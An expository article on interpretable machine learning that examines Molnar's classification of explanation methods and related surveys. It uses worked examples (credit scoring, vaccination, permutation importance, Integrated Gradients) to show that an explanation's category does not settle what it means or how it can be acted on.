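# Molnar's taxonomy of interpretable machine learning, and what explanations mean for action

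## Models, features and explanation methods

Interpretable machine learning is a field of computer science and statistics that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. It uses explanation methods, which take a trained model, and often data, and return something simpler, such as a ranking of inputs, a curve or a short list of rules. Surveys and textbooks sort these methods into kinds. One widely used classification is in Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a free online book that data scientists treat as a reference work. A reader can learn from a classification which methods fit which models, but not what a method's output means or what a doctor or a rejected loan applicant may do based on it.

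### The model as a function

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will repay. For each past borrower, it has a record of income, the share of the credit limit in use (the debt ratio), the number of late payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The first three are features, and the last is the target, the quantity the lender wants to predict. Training is a search for a prediction function f, which takes a list of feature values x and returns a prediction f(x). The predictions should be close to the target on the records and, the lender hopes, on new applicants too.

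A very small model, with invented numbers, might be

z = 1.0 + 0.02 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 0.5 × late payments

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

with income in thousands and f(x) as the predicted probability of repayment. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 5,000 on a credit limit of 10,000 and has paid late twice gets z = 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.7, which makes f(x) about 0.33. If the lender approves only applicants above one half, this applicant gets a rejection, and anyone with a calculator can see why. Real credit scores can be close to this in form. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains models of the same type (logistic regression) and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

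A neural network with 20 features, two layers of 100 units each and one output could replace the formula. It would have 12,301 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all 20 features, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to all 100 units of the next layer. No single parameter describes the effect of the debt ratio the way −3 does in the formula above. That feature has 100 weights, and whether any one of them raises or lowers the score depends on the later weights and on the applicant's other features. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the order of the parameters but not f, so the number at a given place in the list has no fixed meaning either. A reader could inspect every parameter of a large model and still be unable to say why it rejected an applicant.

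Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. He warns that a linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Cynthia Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) includes her definition among the many it collects.

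Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* separates two broad approaches to interpretability. One is to train a model simple enough to read, and the other is to train whichever model predicts best and apply an explanation method afterwards.

### Model, data and world

An explanation of the lender's model might consist of the sentence "A lower debt ratio is better." People can interpret it as a claim about three different things.

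As a claim about the model, the sentence can be checked by computing f. Suppose the rejected applicant asks the bank for a higher credit limit, gets 20,000, and goes on spending as before. The debt ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, z rises to 0.05, f(x) rises to 0.51, and the lender approves the loan. As a claim about the data, the sentence means that past borrowers with low debt ratios repaid more often, which the lender can check by counting records. As a claim about the world, it means that lowering the ratio makes this applicant more likely to repay. That is false here, because the applicant's income and debt haven't changed. Lipton describes requesting a larger credit line as a way to improve a score without changing the ability to pay a debt, and notes that the score may stop predicting well if enough people do it.

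Associations in data can differ from causal effects in the world. Two quantities are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other, and one has a causal effect on the other if changing it would change the other. The standard example in this literature is a model that Caruana and colleagues trained on hospital records in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records had died less often because doctors treated them earlier and more aggressively. As Molnar notes in the chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, the model had no features about the later treatment, and the researchers found the pattern only because they were using a model they could read. The prediction was fine as a forecast under the hospital's existing practice, but a hospital that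 used it to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered asthma patients' risk.

The last distinction is between observing a value and setting it. Lipton mentions that the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether a model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. For example, in an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 are frail. The vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 40% to 20% for the frail and from 5% to 2.5% for the rest. It is given to 160 of the 200 frail people and 80 of the other 800.

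| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flu rate among people observed in this group | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Flu rate if a clinic put all 1,000 people in this group | 6% | 12% |

The first row comes from observing who has had the vaccine. It gives P(flu | vaccinated), the probability of flu given that a person is seen to be vaccinated. The second row comes from an intervention and gives P(flu | do(vaccinated)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model with vaccination as its only feature would learn the first row, and an insurer could use it to predict claims. It would be correct to explain that vaccination raises the model's predicted risk, but anyone who avoided the vaccine for that reason would double their actual risk of flu.

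Adding frailty as a feature fixes the example only because frailty is stipulated to be the sole confounder. With real records, someone has to know what leads people to get vaccinated, which can't be determined from a table of features and outcomes alone. Lipton likewise cautions that methods for finding causes in observational data tend to rely on strong prior assumptions.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, ranks questions about an event using a scheme adapted from Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". Answering *what* happened takes associative reasoning. Answering *how* it happened requires asking which causes, if removed, would have prevented it. *Why* it happened is the hardest question, because answering it means undoing what took place and simulating an alternative. Pearl goes further.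 *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), also a survey, reports his view that explanation requires a causal model of the environment and is impossible at the level of association. That seems right for explanations of the world but too strong for explanations of a model. Anyone who can run a model can set its inputs to whatever they like and watch the prediction change, without any theory of borrowers or patients. Problems arise when they apply the result to actual borrowers or patients.

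### What people want explanations for

Molnar lists three goals for interpretability: to improve a model, to justify it and its predictions, and to discover something. He admits that people who propose new methods rarely say which goal a method serves, and that his own book had no chapter on goals until the third edition.

Improving a model often means catching a shortcut. In the book's *Introduction*, Molnar recalls a classifier of wolves and dogs that relied on the snow in the background. This did not lower its accuracy on test pictures, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the flaw. Improvement can also come from better data. In a competition to forecast water supply, Molnar found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important feature, looked for better snow data, and got a better model.

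What counts as a justification depends on who is asking. Officials who must decide on drought measures want to know why a forecast is so low before they act on it. A regulator wants grounds for believing that a medical device works. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, distinguishes justification from explanation, because a justification gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. He also notes that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true one. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, intentionally or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

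Discovery means using the model to learn about the world. In Molnar's example, a team trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict the yield of almond orchards, then used explanation methods to find how fertilizer and other features affected the predicted yield. A grower would like to treat the result as advice about fertilizer. Whether that is sound depends on the same things as in the flu example, such as whether growers had been giving more fertilizer to trees that were already doing well.

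For the person affected by a decision, the most important purpose of an explanation is to help them contest it. Molnar treats this as part of justification, because a rejected applicant cannot challenge the rejection without some account of why it happened. Lipton argues that a useful explanation must also make claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision when they are. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed this.

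Many systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, where either mistakes have minor consequences or people trust the system after long use. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For instance, a clinical system might optimize cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the medicine. Such incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. Lipton similarly traces the demand for explanation to the gap between what training optimizes and what people care about in use.

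### Molnar's book and the definitions it starts from

Molnar, a statistician by training, was working four days a week in clinical research when he started the book in 2017 as a project for the fifth day. He writes in the second edition's *Preface by the Author* that he had expected to find plenty of textbooks but found research papers and a few blog posts. He published the early chapters online as he wrote them, and the project led to a doctorate on the same subject. Version 1.0 dates from February 21, 2019, and the second edition from March 4, 2022. The third and current edition came out on March 13, 2025. It has 364 pages and added the chapters on goals and on the overview of methods, along with two new methods. Molnar deliberately leaves out the newest techniques in favour of established ones, and discusses the weaknesses of each.

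Molnar's book has never included a formal definition of interpretability. An early version of the chapter *Interpretability* began by saying that no mathematical definition exists, while a later version says only that interpretability is "difficult" to define mathematically. Molnar instead gives two definitions in words. He says he likes the one he credits to Miller, who took it from Biran and Cotton, which defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The other, from Been Kim and co-authors, defines it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result.

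Kim's definition of interpretability at least suggests an experiment. The slides for Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and describe a pilot study based on this definition. Participants assigned a new image to one of several groups after seeing all the images in each group, a few typical ones, both typical and atypical ones, or a random few. The researchers measured accuracy and time. The study had only three participants, who answered 21 questions each, so it is better as an illustration of the definition than as evidence for a method.

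A model can be interpretable under one of the two definitions but not the other. A loan officer who has noticed that the model rejects nearly everyone with two late payments can predict most of its decisions, but may not know whether late payments cause them. "The cause of a decision" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the feature values that led f to give a low score, or whatever in people's lives makes such borrowers default.

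Doshi-Velez and Been Kim consider a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to people in words they understand, though they concede that "a formal definition of explanation remains elusive". They observe that much evaluation in the field relies on researchers knowing a good explanation when they see one. Lipton is more critical. He reasons that either everyone agrees on what "interpretable" means but nobody has managed to write it down, or the word has no settled meaning, and the literature convinced him of the latter. Papers use it to refer to simulatability, decomposability, guarantees about the training algorithm, and after-the-fact accounts that reveal nothing about the model's mechanism. He wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify which sense they mean and show that the model is interpretable in that sense.

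Authors also disagree about how "explainability" relates to "interpretability". Miller treats the two as synonyms, as did Molnar's earlier editions, which reserved "explanation" for accounts of single predictions. In the passages of Molnar's 2025 edition that Zschech and colleagues quote, explainability is the stronger term and requires both interpretability and additional context. Other authors in their collection call a model interpretable if people can make sense of it directly, and speak of explainability when people need a separate explanation instead. A 2021 report by David Broniatowski for NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes an explanation, which describes the mechanism that led to an output, from an interpretation, which relates the output to the purposes and values of the person using it.

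Choosing among these definitions would still not settle what someone can conclude from an explanation, or what they can do with it. In one of Molnar's examples, a phone company has a model that predicts which customers are about to cancel. The marketing team could send them all a voucher, but if they are leaving because the company sends too many emails, emailing the voucher is the wrong response. If an explanation method reports that the number of emails received was the most important feature, the team still does not know whether that describes the model, the records or the customers, or whether sending fewer emails would keep anyone.

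## How Molnar and other surveys classify explanation methods

The phone company could choose from dozens of methods to explain its model of departing customers. Most introductions to the field sort these methods into categories to help readers choose. Molnar described each method by four criteria in earlier editions of his book, and in the 2025 edition he arranges the methods in a tree.

### Four criteria

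In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in an earlier edition of his book, Molnar separates intrinsic interpretability, where the developer keeps the model simple, from post hoc interpretability, where someone analyses the model after training. Post hoc methods also work on simple models, so a short decision tree can have both kinds.

He also sorts methods by what they return, and distinguishes five types of result:

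- A feature summary statistic is a number for each feature, such as its importance, or for each pair of features, such as the strength of their interaction.
- A feature summary visualization is a picture of how a feature relates to the prediction. Some summaries are curves, and Molnar thinks a printed table of their coordinates would be the wrong way to present them.
- Model internals are parts of the model, such as the weights in a linear model or the features and thresholds at which a decision tree splits.
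- A data point can be an existing case that is typical of its class (a prototype) or a newly made one, such as a counterfactual explanation. It helps only if people can make sense of the case itself, which is easier with a photograph than with a table row of several hundred features.
- An interpretable surrogate model is a simple model that someone trains to imitate a complicated one. People then read the surrogate's weights or rules.

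The other two criteria are whether a method is model-specific or model-agnostic, and whether it is local or global. Molnar allows for scopes between local and global, since an analyst may want to explain the predictions for one group of customers.

These criteria constrain each other. Molnar treats interpreting an intrinsically interpretable model as model-specific by definition, because what can be interpreted depends on the kind of model. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they are always post hoc. No method can therefore be both intrinsic and model-agnostic, which leaves three of the four combinations.

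### The tree in the 2025 edition

Molnar's tree in *Methods Overview* first divides the field into models that are interpretable by design and post hoc methods. It then divides post hoc methods into model-specific and model-agnostic ones, and model-agnostic methods into local and global ones.

The type of result is no longer a criterion, so counterfactual and SHAP explanations are now both classified as local, model-agnostic, post hoc methods. Some readers lose a useful distinction as a result. A bank that has to write to a rejected applicant, for example, would want to know that a counterfactual explanation gives an alternative set of feature values, while SHAP gives a list of contributions. The tree also does not divide model-specific methods into local and global, although a saliency map applies to a single image and the features a network has learned apply to the whole network.

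Molnar makes up for some of this in the text. He divides the global methods into feature effect methods, which show how the prediction changes with a feature, and feature importance methods, which rank the features. Among the local methods, he separates attribution methods, which split a whole prediction into a sum of feature effects, from methods that vary one feature at a time. Counterfactual explanations and anchors fall between these two groups because they involve a subset of the features. An anchor is a rule stating which feature values are enough to fix a prediction, however much the others change.

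He is also more careful now about the phrase "interpretable by design". He would call only very sparse linear regressions and very short trees entirely interpretable, "if at all". In a regression with hundreds of features, people can still interpret single coefficients. Another example is a classifier that finds the most similar stored images and returns their most common label. People can understand each prediction by looking at those images, even without an overview of the model.

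The book is mostly about model-agnostic methods, which separate explanations from the model. The case for this separation goes back to *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. Molnar considers flexibility the biggest benefit. A team can replace its model and keep producing the same kind of plot, or keep the model and switch to another kind. By contrast, a team that interprets a linear regression through its coefficients has to learn a new way to interpret its model if it switches to decision rules.

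### Sample, intervene, predict, aggregate

Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* that model-agnostic methods all follow the same four stages (SIPA), despite their unrelated names and different notation. The analyst samples rows of data, intervenes by changing feature values in them, has the model predict on the changed rows, and aggregates the predictions into a number, a curve or a small model.

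Permutation feature importance, a simple example, measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature. Suppose a dataset has four rows and two features, the target is always 2·x1, and the model has learned exactly f(x) = 2·x1. The analyst samples all four rows and intervenes by shuffling x1 from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 1, 4, 3.

| x1 | Target | Prediction | Shuffled x1 | New prediction | New squared error |
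|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

To aggregate, we average the squared errors after shuffling and subtract the original average. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, so x1 has an importance of 4. The model does not use x2, so shuffling it leaves the error unchanged and its importance is 0.

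The result of 4 depends on how the column was shuffled. If the analyst had reversed it to 4, 3, 2, 1, the squared errors would have been 36, 4, 4 and 36, and the importance would have been 20. Scholbeck and colleagues give a formula that avoids chance by combining every row with every observed value of the feature and averaging over all the combinations. For these four rows the result is 10. Leaving out the combinations in which a row keeps its own value gives 13.3. In the book's chapter *Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar recommends this last version only to people who need extremely accurate estimates, because the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of rows.

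Other methods differ from this one in one or two stages. For a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets x1 to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values to get a curve. Without the averaging, each row has its own curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. So whether an explanation is local or global can depend only on whether the analyst averages the predictions at the end, and Scholbeck and colleagues note that people can often convert one kind into the other.

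LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a less obvious fit. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of one row, gets the model's predictions for them, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and trains a simple model on the weighted copies and their predictions. Scholbeck and colleagues treat LIME as a special case but still count it, because they consider training a model a form of aggregation that condenses data into a function.

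An "intervention" in this framework changes only numbers in a table, and not any borrower's debt or patient's treatment.

### Eight common methods

The table below places eight widely used methods by the earlier scheme's criteria. By-design models are those that the earlier scheme calls intrinsic.

| Method | What it does | Stage and reach | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Predicts with a weighted sum of the features | By design, model-specific | Global | Model internals |
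| Decision tree | Predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the features | By design, model-specific | Global; a single path is local | Model internals |
| Partial dependence plot | Shows the average prediction as one feature changes | Post hoc, model-agnostic | Global | Feature summary visualization |
| Permutation feature importance | Measures how much the error grows after shuffling a feature | Post hoc, model-agnostic | Global | Feature summary statistic |
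| LIME | Fits a simple model to the predictions around one case | Post hoc, model-agnostic | Local | Surrogate model |
| SHAP | Divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features | Post hoc, model-agnostic | Local | Feature summary statistic |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finds a similar case with a different prediction | Post hoc, model-agnostic | Local | Data point |
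| Saliency map | Colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the prediction | Post hoc, specific to neural networks | Local | Feature summary visualization |

The classification of several methods is open to dispute. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP as a way to give each feature an importance value for a particular prediction, based on Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for sharing a payout among players. Molnar also lists global SHAP methods, which combine these values across a dataset. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) sorts common methods into a two-by-two table, with SHAP as model-agnostic and TreeSHAP as model-specific. The category in that case depends on the algorithm used to compute the values, since TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees.

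### Blurred lines

Molnar points out such problems himself. In the earlier scheme he conceded that the weights of a linear model are both model internals and feature summary statistics. In *Methods Overview* he gives three more examples of unclear boundaries between categories, and the lender's model from the previous section illustrates two of them.

That model is a logistic regression, which textbooks count as interpretable by design, and its weight for the debt ratio is −3. The weight applies to the intermediate score z, and few people think in units of z. An analyst has to transform the weight to get its effect on the odds of repayment (the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying). When the debt ratio rises by 0.1, the odds fall to 74% of what they were, since e^(−0.3) is 0.74. The effect on the probability differs between people. The same rise lowers the rejected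 applicant's probability of repaying from 0.33 to 0.27, but lowers another applicant's only from 0.95 to 0.93. Molnar says that computing such effects is arguably a post hoc method, and it would work on any other model too.

His example about Shapley values uses a linear model. Multiplying each feature value by its weight gives the feature's effect on the prediction, and subtracting the feature's average effect in the data gives its Shapley value. For the score z, the rejected applicant's debt ratio of 0.5 has an effect of −1.5. If the average borrower has a debt ratio of 0.3, the average effect is −0.9 and the Shapley value is −0.6. An analyst can therefore use a simple model's weights and the data to calculate the output of a method that people usually classify as model-agnostic and post hoc.

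The other example is boosted trees, which predict with the sum of many small decision trees and which people normally consider too complicated to read. But if the developer limits each tree to a single split, each tree depends on only one feature, and the model is a sum of one-feature curves that people can plot and read.

Molnar concludes that interpretability is a fuzzy concept and tells readers to "embrace that fuzziness" and mix approaches freely. This is good advice for someone exploring a model, because it matters little whether logistic regression belongs in one category or another. But the numbers these methods produce have exact meanings. The weight of −3, the factor of 0.74, the drop from 0.33 to 0.27 and the Shapley value of −0.6 all correctly describe how the same model uses the same feature, and an applicant who received one of them without its definition could easily mistake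 it for another.

### How other surveys divide the field

Competing classifications have become common enough that some researchers review the reviews. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, without claiming that the selection was systematic. Nearly all of them distinguish models that are explainable from the start from post hoc methods, model-agnostic from model-specific methods, and local from global explanations. Beyond that, he found four ways of building a taxonomy:

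- By functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from the model. Samek and Müller, for example, separate methods that slightly alter inputs from methods that exploit the model's structure, such as its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). Speith thinks this helps people who develop new methods.
- By result. McDermid and colleagues have categories for feature importance, surrogate models and examples. This suits people who are choosing a method for an application and know what their users need.
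- By conceptual dimension, where each method gets a value on several separate scales. Five of the eleven papers do this. Sokol and Flach have more than 30 dimensions, which is thorough but, in Speith's view, no longer gives an overview.
- By a mixture of these. Four papers divide methods by stage and applicability, and then into explanations by simplification, by feature relevance, visual explanations and local explanations.

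Speith recommends the mixed approach for newcomers because the papers that use it cover so many methods, but he warns that diagrams with four categories on one level suggest that a method belongs to only one of them. LIME could go in all four, since it builds a simplified model of a single prediction, and that model shows which features were relevant, often as a picture.

He then checked how the papers classify popular methods. One paper classifies LIME as a surrogate model, another as an explanation by simplification and a third as a feature importance method. Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactual explanations as local, while McDermid and colleagues classify them as example-based. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a class such as zebras. The papers classify it as either a concept model or a "meta-explanation", a label for methods that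 combine the outputs of other explanation methods.

Many of these disagreements are about names or which property to put first, but one is a direct contradiction. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as based on perturbation (altering inputs) and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller instead place Integrated Gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with those that exploit the model's structure.

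The definition of Integrated Gradients helps explain how this can happen. An analyst picks a baseline input, such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the gradient at the input is 6, but its average along the line is 3. Multiplying that by the difference of 3 gives an attribution of 9, which equals f(3) − f(0). The method uses gradients and evaluates them at a series of altered inputs, so people who understand it correctly will still classify it differently depending on which of these features they focus on.

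Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that adds functioning, result and output format to the conceptual dimensions, and allows a method to have several values on the same dimension. Molnar's earlier criteria come close to this, as they already included the type of result. The second is a searchable database of classified methods. The third is a decision tree that leads people to a method through questions about their situation, such as whether the system they want to explain already exists. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly presents its taxonomy as a graph that researchers can navigate according to their needs.

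A better classification would still leave out some properties that matter to users. Speith mentions fidelity, the extent to which an explanation represents what happens in the model, as a possible further dimension. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, had already named three criteria: predictive accuracy (the model predicts well), descriptive accuracy (the explanation describes the model correctly), and relevance to the audience. None of these follows from a method's category. For example, a LIME surrogate may match the model closely around one applicant and badly around the next.

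In *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) make the most extensive effort to merge the existing schemes. They reviewed more than 70 surveys, discussed over 50 of them in detail and classified more than 50 methods as examples. Their taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. It starts with the problem (the task, the type of data and how interpretable the model already is), moves to the explanation method (its input, output, how users can interact with it and any formal constraints), and ends with metrics for judging the explanations.

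This checklist is useful, and it includes metrics, which Molnar's classifications don't cover. But Schwalbe and Finzel write that designers should first work out what their use requires, and they place the analysis of uses outside the scope of their paper. A hospital could fill in every entry of the taxonomy without establishing what its doctors will do with the explanations.

A later paper, *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025), builds on their work and includes some of this. One of its example prompts instructs a model to find and explain anomalies in aerial images of traffic. The prompt specifies the task and the type of data, but also an audience (the technical operator of the aircraft) and a goal (evidence for why the behaviour is an anomaly).

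### Language models

Most of the methods in Molnar's book date from a time when models typically took a table or an image as input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers increasingly want to know which internal parts produce its answers. They have not agreed on how to classify methods for explaining language models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists four recurring groups: methods based on attention, gradients, feature attribution and examples. The groups overlap, because a gradient method usually returns a feature attribution. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) instead sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain. This is convenient for someone who works with one architecture, but it does little to separate the methods for today's leading language models, because most of those models share the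 same architecture.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes more than 200 papers by the steps of changing a model. Localizing methods identify which component is responsible for a behaviour, and steering methods alter that component. The survey divides localizing methods into six groups and steering methods into three, and gives a formula for each group, the components it applies to, and its limits. Those components include single neurons, attention heads (units that carry information from one token to another) and the residual stream (a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates).

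Two of the localizing groups show why these distinctions matter. In magnitude analysis, researchers rank components by how large their values are on relevant texts. This is fast and requires no extra training, but a component can have a large value that a later layer cancels out. In causal attribution, researchers change a component and measure what happens to the output:

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

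Here o is the component's normal value, õ is the value researchers put in its place, and F is an output of interest, such as the probability of a particular next word. Meng and colleagues used a version of this in 2022 to study how a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". They added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they restored one internal state at a time from an undisturbed run and recorded how much of the probability came back. States that restored much of it carry information the answer depends on.

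This resembles the SIPA stages, except that the intervention takes place inside the model. Magnitude analysis and causal attribution would both belong to the model-specific post hoc branch of Molnar's tree. Zhang and colleagues separate them because magnitude analysis finds components that are active during a behaviour, while causal attribution tests whether the behaviour depends on them, which someone planning to alter a component needs to know. Causal attribution gives better evidence but takes more compute, since each tested component requires another run of the model. The survey therefore recommends magnitude analysis for a first selection, and gradients as a quick approximation to the causal effects.

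### Sorting methods by goal

Another way to classify methods is by what people want to achieve with them. One such classification lists five goals: predicting how a model will behave in new situations, gaining assurance that it has a certain property, persuading other people that it has the property, improving its performance, and debugging it. Researchers can test whether a method serves the first goal by asking people who have studied its output to construct, without access to the model, inputs that produce a given behaviour.

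Assurance and persuasion need separate entries because a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. A heat map over an image may look sensible and convince an auditor even if it hardly depends on the model's parameters. Lipton saw this danger in tuning explanations to satisfy people.

The map's second dimension is how much a person contributes. Adding layers to a neural network may improve its performance, but nobody would call that an explanation method, because it works without anyone having to understand anything. With a saliency map, a person has to look at the picture, draw a conclusion and decide what to change. Some methods are meant only to provide general understanding, which is hard to verify except by checking whether people who use them get better at one of the five goals.

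Molnar's 2025 edition also connects categories to his three goals (improving a model, justifying it and discovering insights), which the four criteria did not do. In *Goals of Interpretability* he credits Adadi and Berrada for the idea and counts their additional goal of control (finding errors) as part of improvement. His justification goal covers both assurance and persuasion, so it does not distinguish a regulator checking whether a medical device is safe from a manufacturer trying to convince the regulator that it is.

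In *Methods Overview*, Molnar says simple models are easier to debug and justify, because the explanation is often a faithful account of how the model reached its prediction. He calls them a mixed bag for insight, because someone who treats the structure of a model as the structure of the world has to defend that step. This is hard if another model predicts better, or if several models predict equally well but have different interpretations (the Rashomon effect).

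Among local methods, Molnar considers counterfactual explanations well suited to justifying a decision, because they report what the model actually predicts for a changed input. He is more doubtful about LIME and SHAP in high-stakes cases, because their outputs are estimates derived from the model. For debugging, he suggests applying local methods to the model's worst prediction to find out whether the case is unusual, the label is wrong or the model is weak. Global methods are more useful for improving the model. One of them, leave one feature out (LOFO), retrains the model without a feature to see how much the error grows, which directly informs whether to keep that feature.

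For neural networks, Molnar also pairs each method with a question. Saliency maps are used to ask how each pixel contributed to a prediction, and influential instances to ask how much one training example mattered to it. These questions are closer to what users need than a category is, although "contributed" still has to be defined.

### Same categories, different questions

Two methods can fall into the same categories under all of Molnar's criteria and still measure different things. Scholbeck and colleagues divide model-agnostic importance measures into performance-based ones, such as permutation importance, and variance-based ones, such as the standard deviation of a partial dependence curve. Both kinds are post hoc, model-agnostic and global, return one number per feature, and follow the SIPA stages.

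The four-row example can show the difference. Suppose the model is still f(x) = 2·x1, but the target is now 5 in every row. The model's predictions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 are off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, for a mean squared error of 5. Shuffling x1 reassigns the same four predictions to different rows, so the error stays at 5 and the permutation importance of x1 is 0. The partial dependence curve still runs through 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, as it did when the model was perfect.

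An analyst who wants to know whether the model uses x1 should look at the standard deviation, since the predictions depend only on x1. If the analyst wants to know whether x1 helps the model predict the target, permutation importance correctly shows that it does not. Molnar makes this distinction in *Permutation Feature Importance*, where he suggests importance measures based on SHAP or partial dependence for finding which features a model used.

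The two kinds also differ in the data they need. On training data, permutation importance can make irrelevant features look important if the model has memorized noise. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in the online manual for the machine-learning software mlr3, therefore recommends separate test data for performance-based methods and says the choice of data matters less for methods that use only predictions. A classification with the same entry for both kinds doesn't show this difference.

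Feature effects have the same problem. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, like partial dependence plots, are global, model-agnostic curves. Suppose x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 1 and 4 and are always equal in the data, and the model is f(x) = x1·x2. The partial dependence plot for x1 averages the model's predictions over all values of x2, including combinations that never occur in the data, such as x1 = 4 and x2 = 1. Since x2 averages 2.5, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 2.5. The ALE plot uses only the values of x2 that occur with each x1, so its slope rises from 1 at the left end to 4 at the right.

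Finer categories help up to a point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that explain a single prediction as a sum of feature contributions, yet it still divides them into four families, tabulates which formal properties each one has, and lists what users should report. The baseline can also vary. In the Integrated Gradients example, moving it from 0 to 2 changes the attribution from 9 to 5 with the same method, model and input.

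The phone company's marketing team faces the same ambiguity. If an analyst tells them that a global, model-agnostic importance method ranked the number of emails first, the ranking could mean that shuffling that column made the forecasts much worse, or that the predicted risk of leaving varied a lot with the number of emails.

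## When an explanation method has a precise interpretation

The marketing team could use the analyst's ranking if they knew which question it answers. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) complain that papers proposing explanation methods rarely state the question their method answers. Their argument has four premises: explanation methods are a kind of statistic, a statistic is reliable in practice only if it has an interpretation, many explanation methods lack one, and people misread the output of methods that lack one.

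### Explanations as statistics

A statistic reduces something large to something small, as the mean reduces a million incomes to one number. Bordt and colleagues apply the idea to prediction functions. A statistic of a function is any rule

F(f, D, x) = a list of k numbers

where f is the prediction function, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and x is a single input. A rule need not use all three. The slope of f at x does not depend on D, and a model's average error on new cases does not depend on x. SHAP uses all three. For some neural-network methods the definition needs a change, because their output depends on the network's parameters and not only on f.

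This definition is deliberately broad. It even covers the sum of a model's predictions for three randomly chosen applicants, which is of no interest. Bordt and colleagues therefore add a second definition, under which a statistic has an *interpretation* if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. An intuitive concept is an idea people have before any theory, such as importance or trust. Average error easily meets this definition, since a low value means that the next prediction will probably be right.

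Feature attribution is their main example of failure. It starts from an intuitive question, "Which features are important for the prediction?", but different methods often give very different answers, so the methods cannot all formalize the same concept. Each may still formalize a concept of its own. In the four-row example, permutation importance and the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve gave conflicting results for x1, but each had a clear meaning.

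The last premise rests on a comparison with the p-value. In a drug trial, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug had no effect. Many readers mistake it for the probability that the drug has no effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. At the usual threshold of 0.05, their test detects 80 of the working drugs and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of the 125 drugs with a p-value below 0.05, 45 (36%) are useless, whereas readers who make this mistake would expect at most 5%.

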